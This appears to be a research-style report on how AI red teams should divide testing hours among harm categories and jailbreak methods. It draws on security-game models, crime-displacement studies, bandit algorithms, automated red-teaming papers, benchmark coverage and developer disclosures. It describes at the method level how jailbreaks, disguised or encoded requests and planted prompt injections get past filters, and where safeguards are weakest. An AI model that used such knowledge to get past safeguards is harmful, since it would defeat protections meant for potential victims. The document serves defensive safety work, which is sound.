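| Division | Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Attacker's payoff from A | Attacker's payoff from B |
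|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from past frequency | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 36 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 20 |
| Equal payoffs | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8 | 8 |

If the team copies the past frequencies, the attacker chooses B and gets 36. The team does best by making the two payoffs equal. Solving 10(1 − c) = 40c gives A a coverage of 0.2, and the attacker then gets 8 from either method. Any other division would raise one method's payoff above 8, and the attacker would choose that method.

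The same rule works for longer lists. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) describes a procedure in which a defender covers each target until the attacker's payoff there falls to a common level, or until resources run out. Methods worth less than that level need no coverage. In this example, a third method worth 5 would get no coverage, because the attacker can already get 8 elsewhere.

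A method that the team doesn't know about is a more serious problem. If the attacker knows a third method worth 30, the attacker's payoff is 30 however the team divides its coverage between A and B. Once the team finds this method, it can cover B at 0.57 and the new method at 0.43, which reduces the attacker's best payoff to about 17.

### Which misusers fit the model

The example assumes that attackers know how well the defences cover each method, that the team knows how much each method is worth to attackers, and that attackers can switch methods with no effort or expense. In the usual model, according to *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019), attackers learn the defender's plan by surveillance. People who misuse a chatbot can't see a red team's timetable, but they can try a method and see whether it works.

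Persistent groups come closest to meeting these assumptions. They can test several methods, open new accounts after a ban and pay for skilled help. The group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware after every detection behaved much like the attacker in the model. Someone who copies a prompt from a forum probably knows only one or two methods and may give up when those stop working.

The attacker's values can also differ from the defender's. A fraudster cares about the money, while the provider should care about the harm to victims. A red team would then need the fraudster's values to predict the next method and its own severity estimates to decide how much that method matters.

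Attackers could exploit a team that learns from its counts of attempts. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* studies this problem in security games. A group that wanted to protect method B could send thousands of low-effort attempts using method A to keep the team working on A. Counting accounts or groups of related attempts, instead of individual attempts, would make this harder but not impossible.

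### How often criminals switch

Criminologists have measured a similar problem, which they call displacement. When prevention efforts make one crime harder to commit, offenders may move to another place, target or method. *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such efforts and found displacement in 26% of the observations.

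The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police, breaks the results down by type. Evaluators looked for a change of method 49 times and found it 11 times (22%). In six cases (12%), they found a drop in crimes that used methods the project had not targeted. With so few cases, the true rate of switching could be anywhere from about 13% to 36%, even if all 49 were independent.

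The 22% is the share of tests that found some switching, not the share of offenders who switched. The guide also warns that displacement may be hard to detect, for instance when offenders move to internet fraud.

Two cases of vehicle theft show how much thieves' alternatives matter. Britain required steering-column locks in new cars from 1970, and new cars fell from 20.9% of stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973. But the overall theft rate stayed about the same, because thieves switched to older cars without the locks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49* calls this one of the few documented cases in which displacement cancelled most of the gains, at least in the short run. In Germany, motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 a year to 50,000 after it began enforcing helmet laws, because a thief without a helmet was easy to spot. Car thefts rose by only about 6,000, and bicycle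 thefts ended slightly below their earlier level.

For thieves, older cars were almost perfect substitutes for new ones, whereas motorcycles were harder to replace, since cars are harder to steal and bicycles are less useful. Jailbreaks are probably more like the cars. A burglar who changes methods may need new tools and skills, but a chatbot user can paste in a different prompt within seconds. The crime figures therefore probably understate how often determined misusers switch methods.

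Crime research may help predict which attackers will switch methods and what they will switch to. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that career criminals are more likely to switch than opportunists, who often give up. According to its *Step 12*, offenders who do switch usually make the easiest change, so they choose methods similar to the blocked one. After a repair, a red team should therefore test close variants of the old attack first. A repair that also stops those variants forces attackers to make a bigger change, which fewer of them will manage.

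### What remains after a repair

In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) attacked a model, repaired it and attacked it again. Their program built each attack from fixed lists of topics, invented identities, goals and tactics, favoring items that had worked before. In the first round, 63.5% of attacks exposed a weakness. The researchers then used the failures to retrain the model that scores answers during training, and used the improved scores to retrain the language model. In the second round, 4.3% of attacks exposed a weakness.

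Liang and colleagues describe the remaining failures as "qualitatively different". They often involved more complex reasoning, or ambiguous requests that some people could consider harmful and others could not. A team that planned its second round from the first round's counts would have spent most of its time on attacks that no longer worked. But the researchers don't report how many of the remaining failures were of each kind, so the change in the mix is harder to assess than the fall in the total.

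The 4.3% is probably too optimistic for deployed systems. The model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the attacks were single text messages. More importantly, the attacking program could change how often it used each item on its lists but, unlike a person, couldn't add new ones. The repair also increased the model's wrongful refusals of harmless test requests from 7% to 10%.

Results from a commercial filter suggest that an update against one threat may do little against others. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed a filter from the security company Sangfor through six updates, each a response to a threat that had got past it. They scored each version from 0 to 100, counting both missed threats and false alarms. The original filter scored 58 on requests disguised in mathematical notation. Five updates aimed at other threats raised this to only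 69, and the update aimed at the disguise raised it to 97. The score on requests for help with gambling rose from 52 to 60 after three updates aimed at other threats, and to 99 after the update aimed at gambling.

An attacker who lost one method could therefore have switched to a very different one and found the filter nearly as weak as before. The researchers tested versions of a filter but didn't follow its users, so the scores don't show how many people switched. No public study appears to follow the same misusers before and after a repair.

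AI attackers that keep attacking after a repair may be especially hard to stop. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), which concerns flaws in software rather than chatbot misuse, an AI attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which an AI defender had changed the code.

### Responding quickly to new methods

If attackers will always find new methods, a provider can try to block each one before many people use it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on six kinds of jailbreak. They gave the defence one successful example of each kind, had a language model write up to 1,000 similar attacks, and trained an input filter on the results. The filter reduced the success rate of the same kinds of attack by 99.6% on average, and that of variants it hadn't seen by 93.6%.

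These are large improvements, but the variants still succeeded at about 6.4% of their former rate, compared with 0.4% for the original kinds. The researchers also chose the variants in advance, so nobody had studied the new filter and looked for a way around it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who learn how the system responds may design attacks against it.

Filters take longer to learn to recognize some attack methods than others. The filter in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) needed only two updates to reach its best performance against jailbreaks that follow a standard template. It needed more updates for encoded requests and requests in a less widely used language.

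Ming and colleagues report results from a product in use. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor had to add protection against 15 new threats, and its automated system dealt with 14 of them. It failed on an attack in a language for which it couldn't generate good training examples. For the six threats the researchers describe in detail, an update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. These are the company's own figures, and they cover only threats it noticed.

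The repair time also starts when staff confirm the threat, so it leaves out how long the method worked before anyone noticed. If detection takes ten days, cutting the repair from three days to one reduces total exposure by only 15%, from 13 days to 11. Faster detection would help more. One way to do this, Piet and colleagues suggest, is to take the disguise from a suspicious prompt and check whether it also gets answers to other harmful requests. This check missed more jailbreaks overall than their retrained detector but caught some new kinds that the detector had missed.

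A red team can check whether a repair is broad enough. Clymer and colleagues propose that, when someone finds a jailbreak, the developer should edit it into many versions and give each to a different red teamer. If most of the red teamers soon get their versions to work again, the repair probably stopped only the original wording.

Rapid response works best when each failure does little harm, as Peng and colleagues note, because the provider then has time to act. It is a poor main defence if a few answers could contribute to a catastrophe, so a red team has to find the weaknesses that allow such answers before the model is released.

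### Splitting the hours three ways

A team can divide its hours among common methods, the worst case and a search that doesn't follow a list. There appears to be no tested rule for the three shares, but the earlier example suggests how to set them.

Suppose 90% of attackers now use method A, where a success is worth 10 to the attacker, and the rest use method B, where it is worth 40. Each success does harm equal to that value. Spending x hours of red-teaming on a method lets the defences stop a share 1 − e^(−0.05x) of the attempts that use it. Some attackers switch to whichever method gains them more, and the rest never switch. The following divisions of 50 hours leave the least expected harm.

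| Attackers who switch freely | Hours on A | Hours on B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 17 |
| 10% | 26 | 24 |
| 20% | 21 | 29 |
| 44% or more | 11 | 39 |

The last row is the security-game solution. It equalizes payoffs, so expected harm stays at about 5.7 per attempt whatever attackers do. That makes it the safest choice for a team that has no idea how many attackers will switch. Under the first division, expected harm is 3.4 if nobody switches and 17.2 if everyone does, so the security-game division leads to less expected harm once more than about one attacker in six switches.

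The share of red-teaming effort spent on common methods should be larger when most misusers are casual and copy methods they find. It should also increase after a major change to the model, which could reopen old weaknesses. If the old attacks keep failing, a short repeat test may be enough, and the team can move the remaining hours elsewhere.

The share of effort spent on the worst case should depend on how severe it would be and how quickly the provider could respond. It should also be larger if determined groups are likely to use the system.

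The third share protects against methods that nobody has listed. The January 2026 follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that bugs in the surrounding software could create effective jailbreaks, and a list of ways to phrase a request would not include such bugs. It also concludes that people must red-team regularly to complement automated tests, because a team that relies on a limited set of test cases can end up with defences that fit only those cases.

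The example can also be used to estimate roughly when an open search is worth the hours it takes. Suppose 20% of attackers switch freely, and all of them already know a third method, worth 30, that the team hasn't found. Moving 10 of the 50 hours from A and B to an open search would reduce expected harm if it had more than about a 26% chance of finding and closing the third method. If the team isn't sure that such a method exists, the chance would have to be higher.

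Teams won't know these probabilities in advance, but they can record how many serious weaknesses each part of the work finds per hour. If the open search keeps finding methods that get past the current defences, it should get more time. If it finds nothing, the team should first check whether the testers had enough skill and freedom, since the same people may have run out of ideas.

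## Programs that choose which attack to test next

A human red team might review its results and shift its effort once a week, but a program can do so after every test. Some programs keep a running count of what has worked and use it to choose the next harm category or attack method. This usually finds more successful attacks than spreading tests evenly, though not necessarily the most harmful ones.

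### The bandit problem

Statisticians call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler has a limited number of coins and several machines with unknown payout rates. The gambler can keep playing the machine that has paid best so far or try the others, one of which may be better. For a red team, each machine is a cell of the grid, each coin is a test, and a payout is a successful attack.

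One simple rule is epsilon-greedy. Before each test, the program picks a cell at random with a small probability ε, say 10%. Otherwise it picks the cell with the highest success rate so far. After the test, it updates that cell's success rate.

Thompson sampling explores more where there are fewer test results. For each cell, with s successes in n tests, the program draws a random number from a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and n − s + 1. This distribution describes which success rates are plausible given the cell's record, and it narrows as the number of tests grows. The program tests the cell with the highest draw and updates its record. The three rounds below use invented numbers and show each cell's record in brackets.

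| Round | Draw for A | Draw for B | Draw for C | Cell tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 (8 of 20) | 0.21 (3 of 20) | 0.47 (0 of 2) | C | Attack fails |
| 2 | 0.45 (8 of 20) | 0.15 (3 of 20) | 0.12 (0 of 3) | A | Attack succeeds |
| 3 | 0.36 (9 of 21) | 0.24 (3 of 20) | 0.41 (0 of 3) | C | Attack succeeds |

Before the first round, A had about a 75% chance of being tested, C 22%, and B 3%. B had a better record than C, but its 20 tests already suggested that it was worse than A, while C's two failures gave little information about it. After the third round, C's chance rose to about 30%. Epsilon-greedy would have given A a 93% chance and B and C about 3% each in every round.

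Both rules need many tests to separate similar options. Telling a 15% success rate from a 10% one with reasonable confidence takes roughly 700 tests of each. *Red-Bandit* (2025) describes a program that chooses among attack styles and suggests that the same approach could choose among human red teamers. But if each attempt takes a person five hours, 700 attempts take 3,500 hours, so bandit rules are much better suited to automated attackers.

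### Adaptive rules against an even spread

*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) compared three adaptive rules with an even spread of tests. Their program, which they built for an Amazon competition on attacking AI coding assistants, could choose among seven types of attack. In each trial, it spread 200 practice conversations evenly over the seven types and then followed one of the rules for 200 more. One of the adaptive rules, upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus to each type's success rate, larger for types it has tested less, and picks the type with the highest total.

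| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 78% | 29% | 80% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| UCB | 84% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 84% | 70.5% | 87% |

An adaptive rule can gain much only if the attack types differ in how often they succeed. Against Llama, six of the seven types succeeded at least 79% of the time when tests were spread evenly across them, so there was little room for improvement. The gain against Claude is far too large to be chance, but differences of a few percentage points between the adaptive rules could easily be, since each figure comes from a single run.

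Horal and colleagues used UCB in the competition because it kept testing a wider range of attacks. Against Llama, epsilon-greedy tried one attack type in 147 of its 200 conversations, while UCB tried no type in more than 57 and had almost the same success rate.

The researchers also used the rules to choose among ten harm categories, such as phishing and ransomware, while UCB still chose the attack type. Epsilon-greedy did best, at 87.5%, and the even spread did worst, at 84%. If each rule had 200 conversations, that gap is only one standard error, so it is weak evidence for epsilon-greedy. With so few tests per category, UCB's bonuses outweighed the differences in success, so it hardly adapted.

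### Past records, fit and feedback

A red team's program can often start from records of earlier tests. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) separates three kinds of information that can help: past success rates, how well an attack fits the request, and feedback from earlier requests in the same run. The researchers used a fixed library of 30 published attacks, allowed five tries per request, and took past success rates from 50 other requests. A language model judged the fit from short descriptions of each attack. When the program used feedback without these fit judgments, it did so through Thompson sampling.

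The table shows the percentage of requests for which at least one of the five tries succeeded.

| Model and defence | Past rates only | Past rates and fit | Past rates and feedback | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, no added defence | 90 | 90 | 87 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2, no added defence | 77 | 79 | 78 | 80 |
| GPT-5.2, defence that reconstructs the user's intent | 62 | 67 | 62 | 67 |
| GPT-5.2, filter for harmful content | 19 | 28 | 25 | 35 |

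Past success rates predicted well which attacks would work until the researchers added the filter. The attack with the best record then fell out of the top ten, and the attack previously ranked seventh became the most effective. Feedback and fit recovered part of the loss, but with all three kinds of information, the program still succeeded less than half as often as it had without the filter.

Feedback can also make results worse when the old records are still accurate. Against Gemma, Thompson sampling succeeded on the first try for 50% of requests, compared with 59% for the fixed ranking. One likely reason is that the researchers gave each past rate the weight of about five tests, although it came from 50 requests. The random draws therefore often moved a good attack down the list. A larger weight would help when the records are accurate but slow the program down when they aren't.

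With no past records, Thompson sampling raised the success rate within five tries against GPT-5.2 to 64%, compared with 19% for a random order. Judging fit raised it only to 55% and used about 12,000 tokens per request, several times as many as the attacks used. The program could reuse stored results for about 90% of the input tokens, which reduces the extra expense.

These results measure how quickly a program finds a known attack that works. They don't show whether it would discover a new one.

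### CART and the pull of easy successes

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses Thompson sampling to choose among 12 risk categories. The program tests every category once before it starts to adapt, and after each test it updates that category's record with an automated judge's verdict. Each run had 1,000 rounds for chat models and 3,200 for agents. For every model that had a baseline, CART found a higher failure rate than sending benchmark prompts unchanged.

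This comparison doesn't show how much Thompson sampling contributed, because CART also rewrote the prompts and learned from earlier answers. A better baseline would use the same model to write the tests but spread them evenly over the categories.

The effect on where the tests went is clearer. In one 99-round run, the first 12 rounds found no failures. The program then ran 58 of the remaining 87 tests in two categories, about four times as many as an even spread would have given them.

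Concentrating on weak areas is useful only if those areas are also important. In one family of tests, CART spent most of its effort on categories in which a model fails to express uncertainty or builds on an earlier falsehood. These faults matter for reliability but have little to do with misuse. Zhang and colleagues give each failure a risk score that includes severity, but their formula for choosing a category counts only passes and failures.

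The same would happen with harm categories. Suppose attacks on one cell succeed 40% of the time and each success does 1 unit of harm, while attacks on another succeed 1% of the time and each success does 100 units. The second cell has more expected harm per attempt, but Thompson sampling would soon run nearly all its tests on the first. After 1,000 tests it might have produced 400 successes, most of them versions of one weakness.

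The search-theory rule avoids this repetition because it values each additional hour in a cell less than the one before, whereas a standard bandit gives the 400th success the same reward as the first. A red team could instead reward only successes that require a new fix.

### Severity weights and minimum effort

Multiplying each Thompson draw by the cell's severity takes harm into account, but it also makes the program's choices very sensitive to the severity estimate. In the earlier example, suppose a success in A does 1 unit of harm and a success in C does 100. Starting from the record before round 1, C would need about 240 failures before its weighted average fell to A's. If C's severity were 1,000, it would need about 2,400. The search-theory rule was much less sensitive to severity. A team that uses severity weights should therefore limit the share of tests that any one cell can receive.

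A minimum number of tests per cell protects against an unlucky start. CART's minimum of one test per category is very low, because a single test has a 95% chance of missing a weakness that shows up in 5% of attempts. Finding such a weakness at least once with 95% probability takes 59 tests per cell. That is 708 tests for 12 categories, most of a 1,000-round budget, and 11,800 for a grid of 200 cells. Teams with smaller budgets have to accept a weaker guarantee or combine cells that the same repair would protect.

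*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that weights each category and requires minimum levels of variety and coverage. On one open model, the program found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities across six categories, while human experts found 12 with the same query budget. They report that the coverage rule prevented blind spots and the variety rule stopped the program from repeating one template.

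Their coverage rule counts a category as covered only if an attack there scores above a threshold. A category in which the model is robust would therefore remain uncovered after thousands of tests, and the rule would still favor attacking it. Requiring a minimum amount of effort in each category avoids this problem because the program can meet the requirement without finding a successful attack.

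### Searches that reward variety

Some programs reward variety directly. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a single harmfulness score can lead a search to keep selecting one effective family of attacks. Rainbow Teaming, which Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by keeping the best attack it has found for each combination of risk category and attack style, called a cell. The program alters a stored attack to suit a cell, tests it, and keeps the new version if it works better than that cell's current attack, so a very successful attack in one cell can't replace a weaker one in another.

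*RainbowPlus* (2025) points out that storing only one attack per cell limits variety within the cell, and that Rainbow Teaming's pairwise comparisons of attacks use a lot of computation. Ruby Teaming, a follow-up to Rainbow Teaming, added a memory of earlier attacks. *T-MAP* (2026) extends the grid to agents and judges both their answers and the actions they take with tools. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels each cell with an understandable strategy, which helps defenders group the results and decide what to repair first.

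These searches work well at reducing repetition but only partly correct misplaced effort. If every cell counts equally, improving a harmless attack counts as much as improving a catastrophic one, so the search still needs severity weights. An empty cell is also hard to interpret, since the model may be robust there or the attacking program may not be good enough.

### Forecasts for cells where every test fails

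A bandit can't distinguish between two cells with the same number of tests and no successes. This seriously limits its use in the most harmful categories, where providers have the strongest safeguards.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from failed tests. They estimate the probability that a query would produce a harmful answer if someone sent it many times, instead of recording whether one answer was harmful. A query that works once in 10,000 tries will almost certainly fail in an ordinary test but may still succeed after release.

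A larger set of queries will usually include one with a higher probability of success. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. The researchers found that, for the most effective queries, it roughly follows

−log Q(n) = c · n^(−k),

where c and k are constants that they estimate from the ten most effective queries in a small test.

Suppose Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ Q has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in n, it will be about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000. The most effective query in 100,000 would then produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, although the small test may not have produced one at all.

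The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the most effective query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce a harmful answer. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any useful answer. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, so it could badly underestimate the risk from attackers who adapt.

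Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to divide a budget between two AI attackers, one of which was 10 to 100 times as expensive per query. After a small test of each, they used the forecasts to predict which attacker would find the more effective query if it received the whole remaining budget. The predictions were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for a baseline that always made the more common choice, a modest gain of about 20 correct choices. The forecasts did better when the choice mattered more. They were right 79% of the time when the two attackers' results differed by more than a factor of 100.

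A red team could use similar forecasts to choose between severe cells where no attack has succeeded. But it would need access to the model's output probabilities or enough computing power to repeat each query many times.

### How judge errors misdirect the search

Most of these programs learn from an automated judge, so its errors can determine which attacks they test next. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that simple pattern-matching judges flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless answers. If 50 of 1,000 attempts really succeed, such a judge flags 45 of them and 285 of the other 950, so only 14% of the reported successes are real.

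A bandit makes the judge's errors matter more because it favors cells with the highest reported success rates. If no attacks succeed in one cell but the judge wrongly marks 30% of the answers as successful attacks, that cell will look better than one where 20% of attacks succeed and the judge is nearly always right. The bandit will then run most of its tests in the first cell, where every reported success is an error.

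*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated judges against 6,442 human-verified answers and found that the judges substantially overstated attack success, especially for attacks that try many variations of a request until one appears to work. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, 100 failed attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success.

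Some judges do much better, such as the one in *SIRAJ* (2025), which agreed with human labels in 94 of 100 agent tests. But agreement can be misleading when successes are rare. If only five of 100 attacks work, a judge that never reports a success still agrees with people 95% of the time.

CART's reported failure rate also varied with the judge, from 27.7% to 77% with the same attacker and target models. Differences in scoring explain only part of this range, because each judge's verdicts also influenced which tests came next. Six other models reviewed 282 verdicts from one run and agreed with 98.9% of the pass-or-fail decisions, but as language models they may share the original judge's blind spots.

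When a program uses earlier results to choose its next attack, it can be worth missing some successful attacks to avoid false alarms. For malicious code, Horal and colleagues rejected a judge that caught 99% of cases, since only 62.5% of its alarms were correct. They chose one that caught 75%, with 88% of its alarms correct, because false alarms would have misdirected the choice of attacks.

A team can also correct the reported rates. If a judge flags a share η of real successes and φ of failures, and reports an overall success rate m, the true rate is approximately (m − φ)/(η − φ). With the pattern-matching judge above, a reported rate of 33% corresponds to a true rate of 5%. Both η and φ can differ between cells, so people should check a sample of successes and failures in a cell before it receives a large share of the tests.

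## What red teams and benchmarks cover today

An automated attacker chooses from lists of categories and methods that people have written. These lists often come from public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests that anyone can run. The main benchmarks leave out whole types of published attack. Developers also test their own models, but they usually publish the results without the hours they spent on each harm category.

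### A catalogue of published attacks

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the security company Palo Alto Networks, compares six benchmarks with the attacks that researchers have published. The team used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to find 6,366 mentions of attacks on deployed models in 932 papers from an online database of research on attacking language models. Merging different names for the same attack left 2,521 groups, which the team sorted into a catalogue of 507 attack types. The catalogue includes 106 types that no paper in the collection mentions, which the team added from other security literature or by working out what attackers could do.

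The merging made a large difference. One attack, GCG, appears under 29 names in 376 papers, so an analyst who counted names would mistake it for 29 methods. GCG is a program that uses a model's internal calculations to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply.

The researchers then placed each attack type in a grid, with four rows for the attacker's targets and six columns for the defences the attack gets around. For example, disguised text gets past filters, while images or sound can get past safety measures designed for text. A dagger marks the cells that the three main benchmarks cover.

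| Target | Overriding instructions | Persuasion | Disguise | Images or sound | Planted text | Model internals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safety training | 78 † | 108 † | 125 † | 53 † | 0 | 13 | 377 |
| Hijacking the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 † | 0 | 68 |
| Stealing information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 † | 13 | 35 |
| Disrupting the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 27 |

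About 74.4% of the catalogued attack types aim to bypass safety training. The effective number of targets is 1.7 out of four and the effective number of techniques is 5.0 out of six, so published attacks vary much more in technique than in target. Part of this difference could come from how the catalogue is divided, since splitting one row into finer types makes that row look larger.

The rows also don't separate types of harm. A scam letter, malware code and weapons instructions all belong in the top row if the model only has to write them, so the grid can't show whether researchers neglect fraud in favour of weapons.

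### How far to trust the labels

Gemini assigned about 95% of the attack groups to a type by reading their descriptions. Human reviewers checked 200 of these labels and judged 92% correct, but that figure depends on how strict the reviewer is. Two experts separately reviewed 115 attacks, and one accepted 92% of the labels while the other accepted only 72%, mostly because the second wanted more specific types.

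The experts chose the same cell for 86% of the attacks and the same type for 70%. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with Gemini on the target 94.5% of the time, on the cell 80.5% of the time and on the exact type 63% of the time. The row totals are therefore fairly reliable, but a cell with one or two types could easily be empty if someone else did the labelling.

Gemini also missed nine of the 85 attacks that a reviewer found in a sample of 13 papers. All nine were little known, so the catalogue probably underrepresents rare attacks.

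The collection of papers has gaps too. Iyer and colleagues checked it for 26 relevant attack papers cited by an independent survey and found only eight. Other papers in the collection described the techniques from the missing 18, which suggests the list of types is more complete than the list of papers.

### Six cells out of 24

HarmBench tests jailbreaks with 18 attack methods and 510 harmful behaviours, and all of its methods fall in the top row. InjecAgent (1,054 cases) and AgentDojo (629 cases) test whether planted instructions can hijack an agent's tools or steal information.

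Together, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover six of the 24 cells, or 25%. HarmBench has only two or three methods in two of those cells, and leaving out those cells reduces coverage to four cells, or 17%. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, and HarmBench covers neither of them, although Iyer and colleagues describe the three benchmarks as having no cells in common. The benchmarks AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add no new cells.

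The result is very different if we count attack types instead of cells, since the six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 types, or 81%. The researchers prefer to count by cell because a type of attack can be dangerous even if few people have published on it. But that method treats every cell as equally important, which is no easier to defend. It also counts a cell with 125 attack types as fully covered if a benchmark includes at least five methods from it.

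### Why an empty cell may not need testing

Some of the gaps look worth filling. One published attack made reasoning models use up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. Another cut a service's capacity to 1% of normal with five requests a minute. All six benchmarks score what the model writes, so a correct answer would pass however much computing it used. Testing for such attacks would require measuring time and expense.

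Other cells matter less to some developers. Several attacks on model internals require direct access to the model's calculations, which customers of a hosted chatbot don't have. Developers of open-weight models have more reason to study these attacks, although they can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

A cell can also be empty because of how attacks were labelled. The catalogue lists no attack types for stealing information through planted text, but InjecAgent alone has 544 tests for this.

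Most importantly, the catalogue counts the attacks that researchers publish rather than those that misusers attempt. GCG appears in more than 40% of the papers that mention any attack, but Microsoft's red team, in a 2025 account of testing 100 AI products, advised that attackers rarely need gradient calculations like GCG's because simple prompts often work. Service disruption has the smallest share of the catalogue, at 5% of attack types, but it was the most common aim of the instructions that Khodayari and Acharya found planted on the web. Those instructions were much cruder than the published attacks.

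A red team can therefore use the catalogue as a list of things to consider, but not to decide how many hours to spend on each.

### What developers publish about their own testing

In a 2024 paper, OpenAI described how it plans external red-teaming. Before testing starts, its staff set priorities based on the new model's expected capabilities, problems with earlier models and likely uses. Outside experts can then add their own concerns. This is a sensible way to choose topics, but it doesn't determine how much time each should get.

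The company's 2025 system card for GPT-5 did give a total for external red-teaming. More than 400 testers spent over 9,000 hours on it, or about 22 hours each. The card gives one total for all four priorities, which were violent attack planning, biological weapons, jailbreaks and prompt injection. The first two are harm categories and the last two are methods, so a test that used a jailbreak to get help with biological weapons could count under either.

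OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows more clearly how tests differ between harm categories. A fixed set of jailbreak tests covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attack programs generated the prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and half came from a program that was not used to train Astra. Outside specialists also tested the model's capabilities in biology and cybersecurity.

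To test a wider range of safety categories, OpenAI used real conversations from its products, chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. This sample reflects neither frequency nor severity, and OpenAI warns that its error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The method is a reasonable way to measure progress on known problems, but the results are success rates, which don't show how many hours of testing each category received.

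Developers also change their priorities as models improve. According to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, OpenAI planned to hire red-teaming organisations as part of its work against cyber misuse. Scores on a hacking test had risen from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a few months later. OpenAI was responding to this increase in capability rather than to the number of people who had tried to misuse its models.

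Microsoft's account of red-teaming 100 products breaks the work down by product type rather than by hours spent on each harm category. Microsoft recommends starting from what a system can do and where people will use it, then choosing attacks that could cause real harm in that setting. A red team that followed this advice would test a medical assistant and a coding agent very differently, even if both ran on the same model.

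### Bug bounties for the most severe harms

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report a weakness. In 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of certain safeguards. OpenAI's bounty covered biological and chemical questions, and Anthropic's covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An Anthropic bounty in 2024 also included cybersecurity.

These rules strongly affect what people look for. Someone who finds a reliable way to get a model to write scam letters can't claim a reward meant for biology. The rules also affect research that uses the submissions. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 jailbreaks, some of them from Anthropic's bounty, and many had been developed against bioweapon safeguards.

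A narrow bounty can still help in other categories if it finds a weakness in the model's general refusal training, but it helps less if the weakness is in a filter that screens only for biological misuse.

### Safeguards are stronger against biological misuse

The strength of safeguards is some indirect evidence of where developers have put their effort. UK AISI reports that jailbreaks are often much easier to find outside biological misuse, even for the same model. The head of its red team estimates that finding one takes five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other misuse, a 30-fold difference.

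UK AISI suggests two reasons for the difference between categories. Developers build some monitoring systems for a single kind of misuse, so those systems don't help against other kinds. Categories with few harmless uses are also easier to block. A filter that stops questions about making a pathogen more dangerous will inconvenience some biologists, but one that stops requests for persuasive business letters would block ordinary work for far more people.

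Protection can also be uneven within a category. The institute found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak, even in categories where they were well protected against other requests. A red team that tried only a few examples could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a category is protected.

More capable models don't automatically have stronger safeguards. UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from one of the public agent competitions, and the test scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort developers put into defences. If so, the gap between categories partly reflects developers' choices.

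### What official guidance asks for

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Ordinary fraud isn't one of the four. Developers also have to look for other large-scale risks. In our terms, the Code addresses likelihood and severity directly, but it addresses coverage mainly by listing the four risks.

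In its draft guidance on misuse, revised in January 2025, NIST asks developers to describe how particular kinds of attacker could misuse a model and how much harm could result. It also recommends that red teams have resources similar to those of real attackers, which affects how many hours each test needs.

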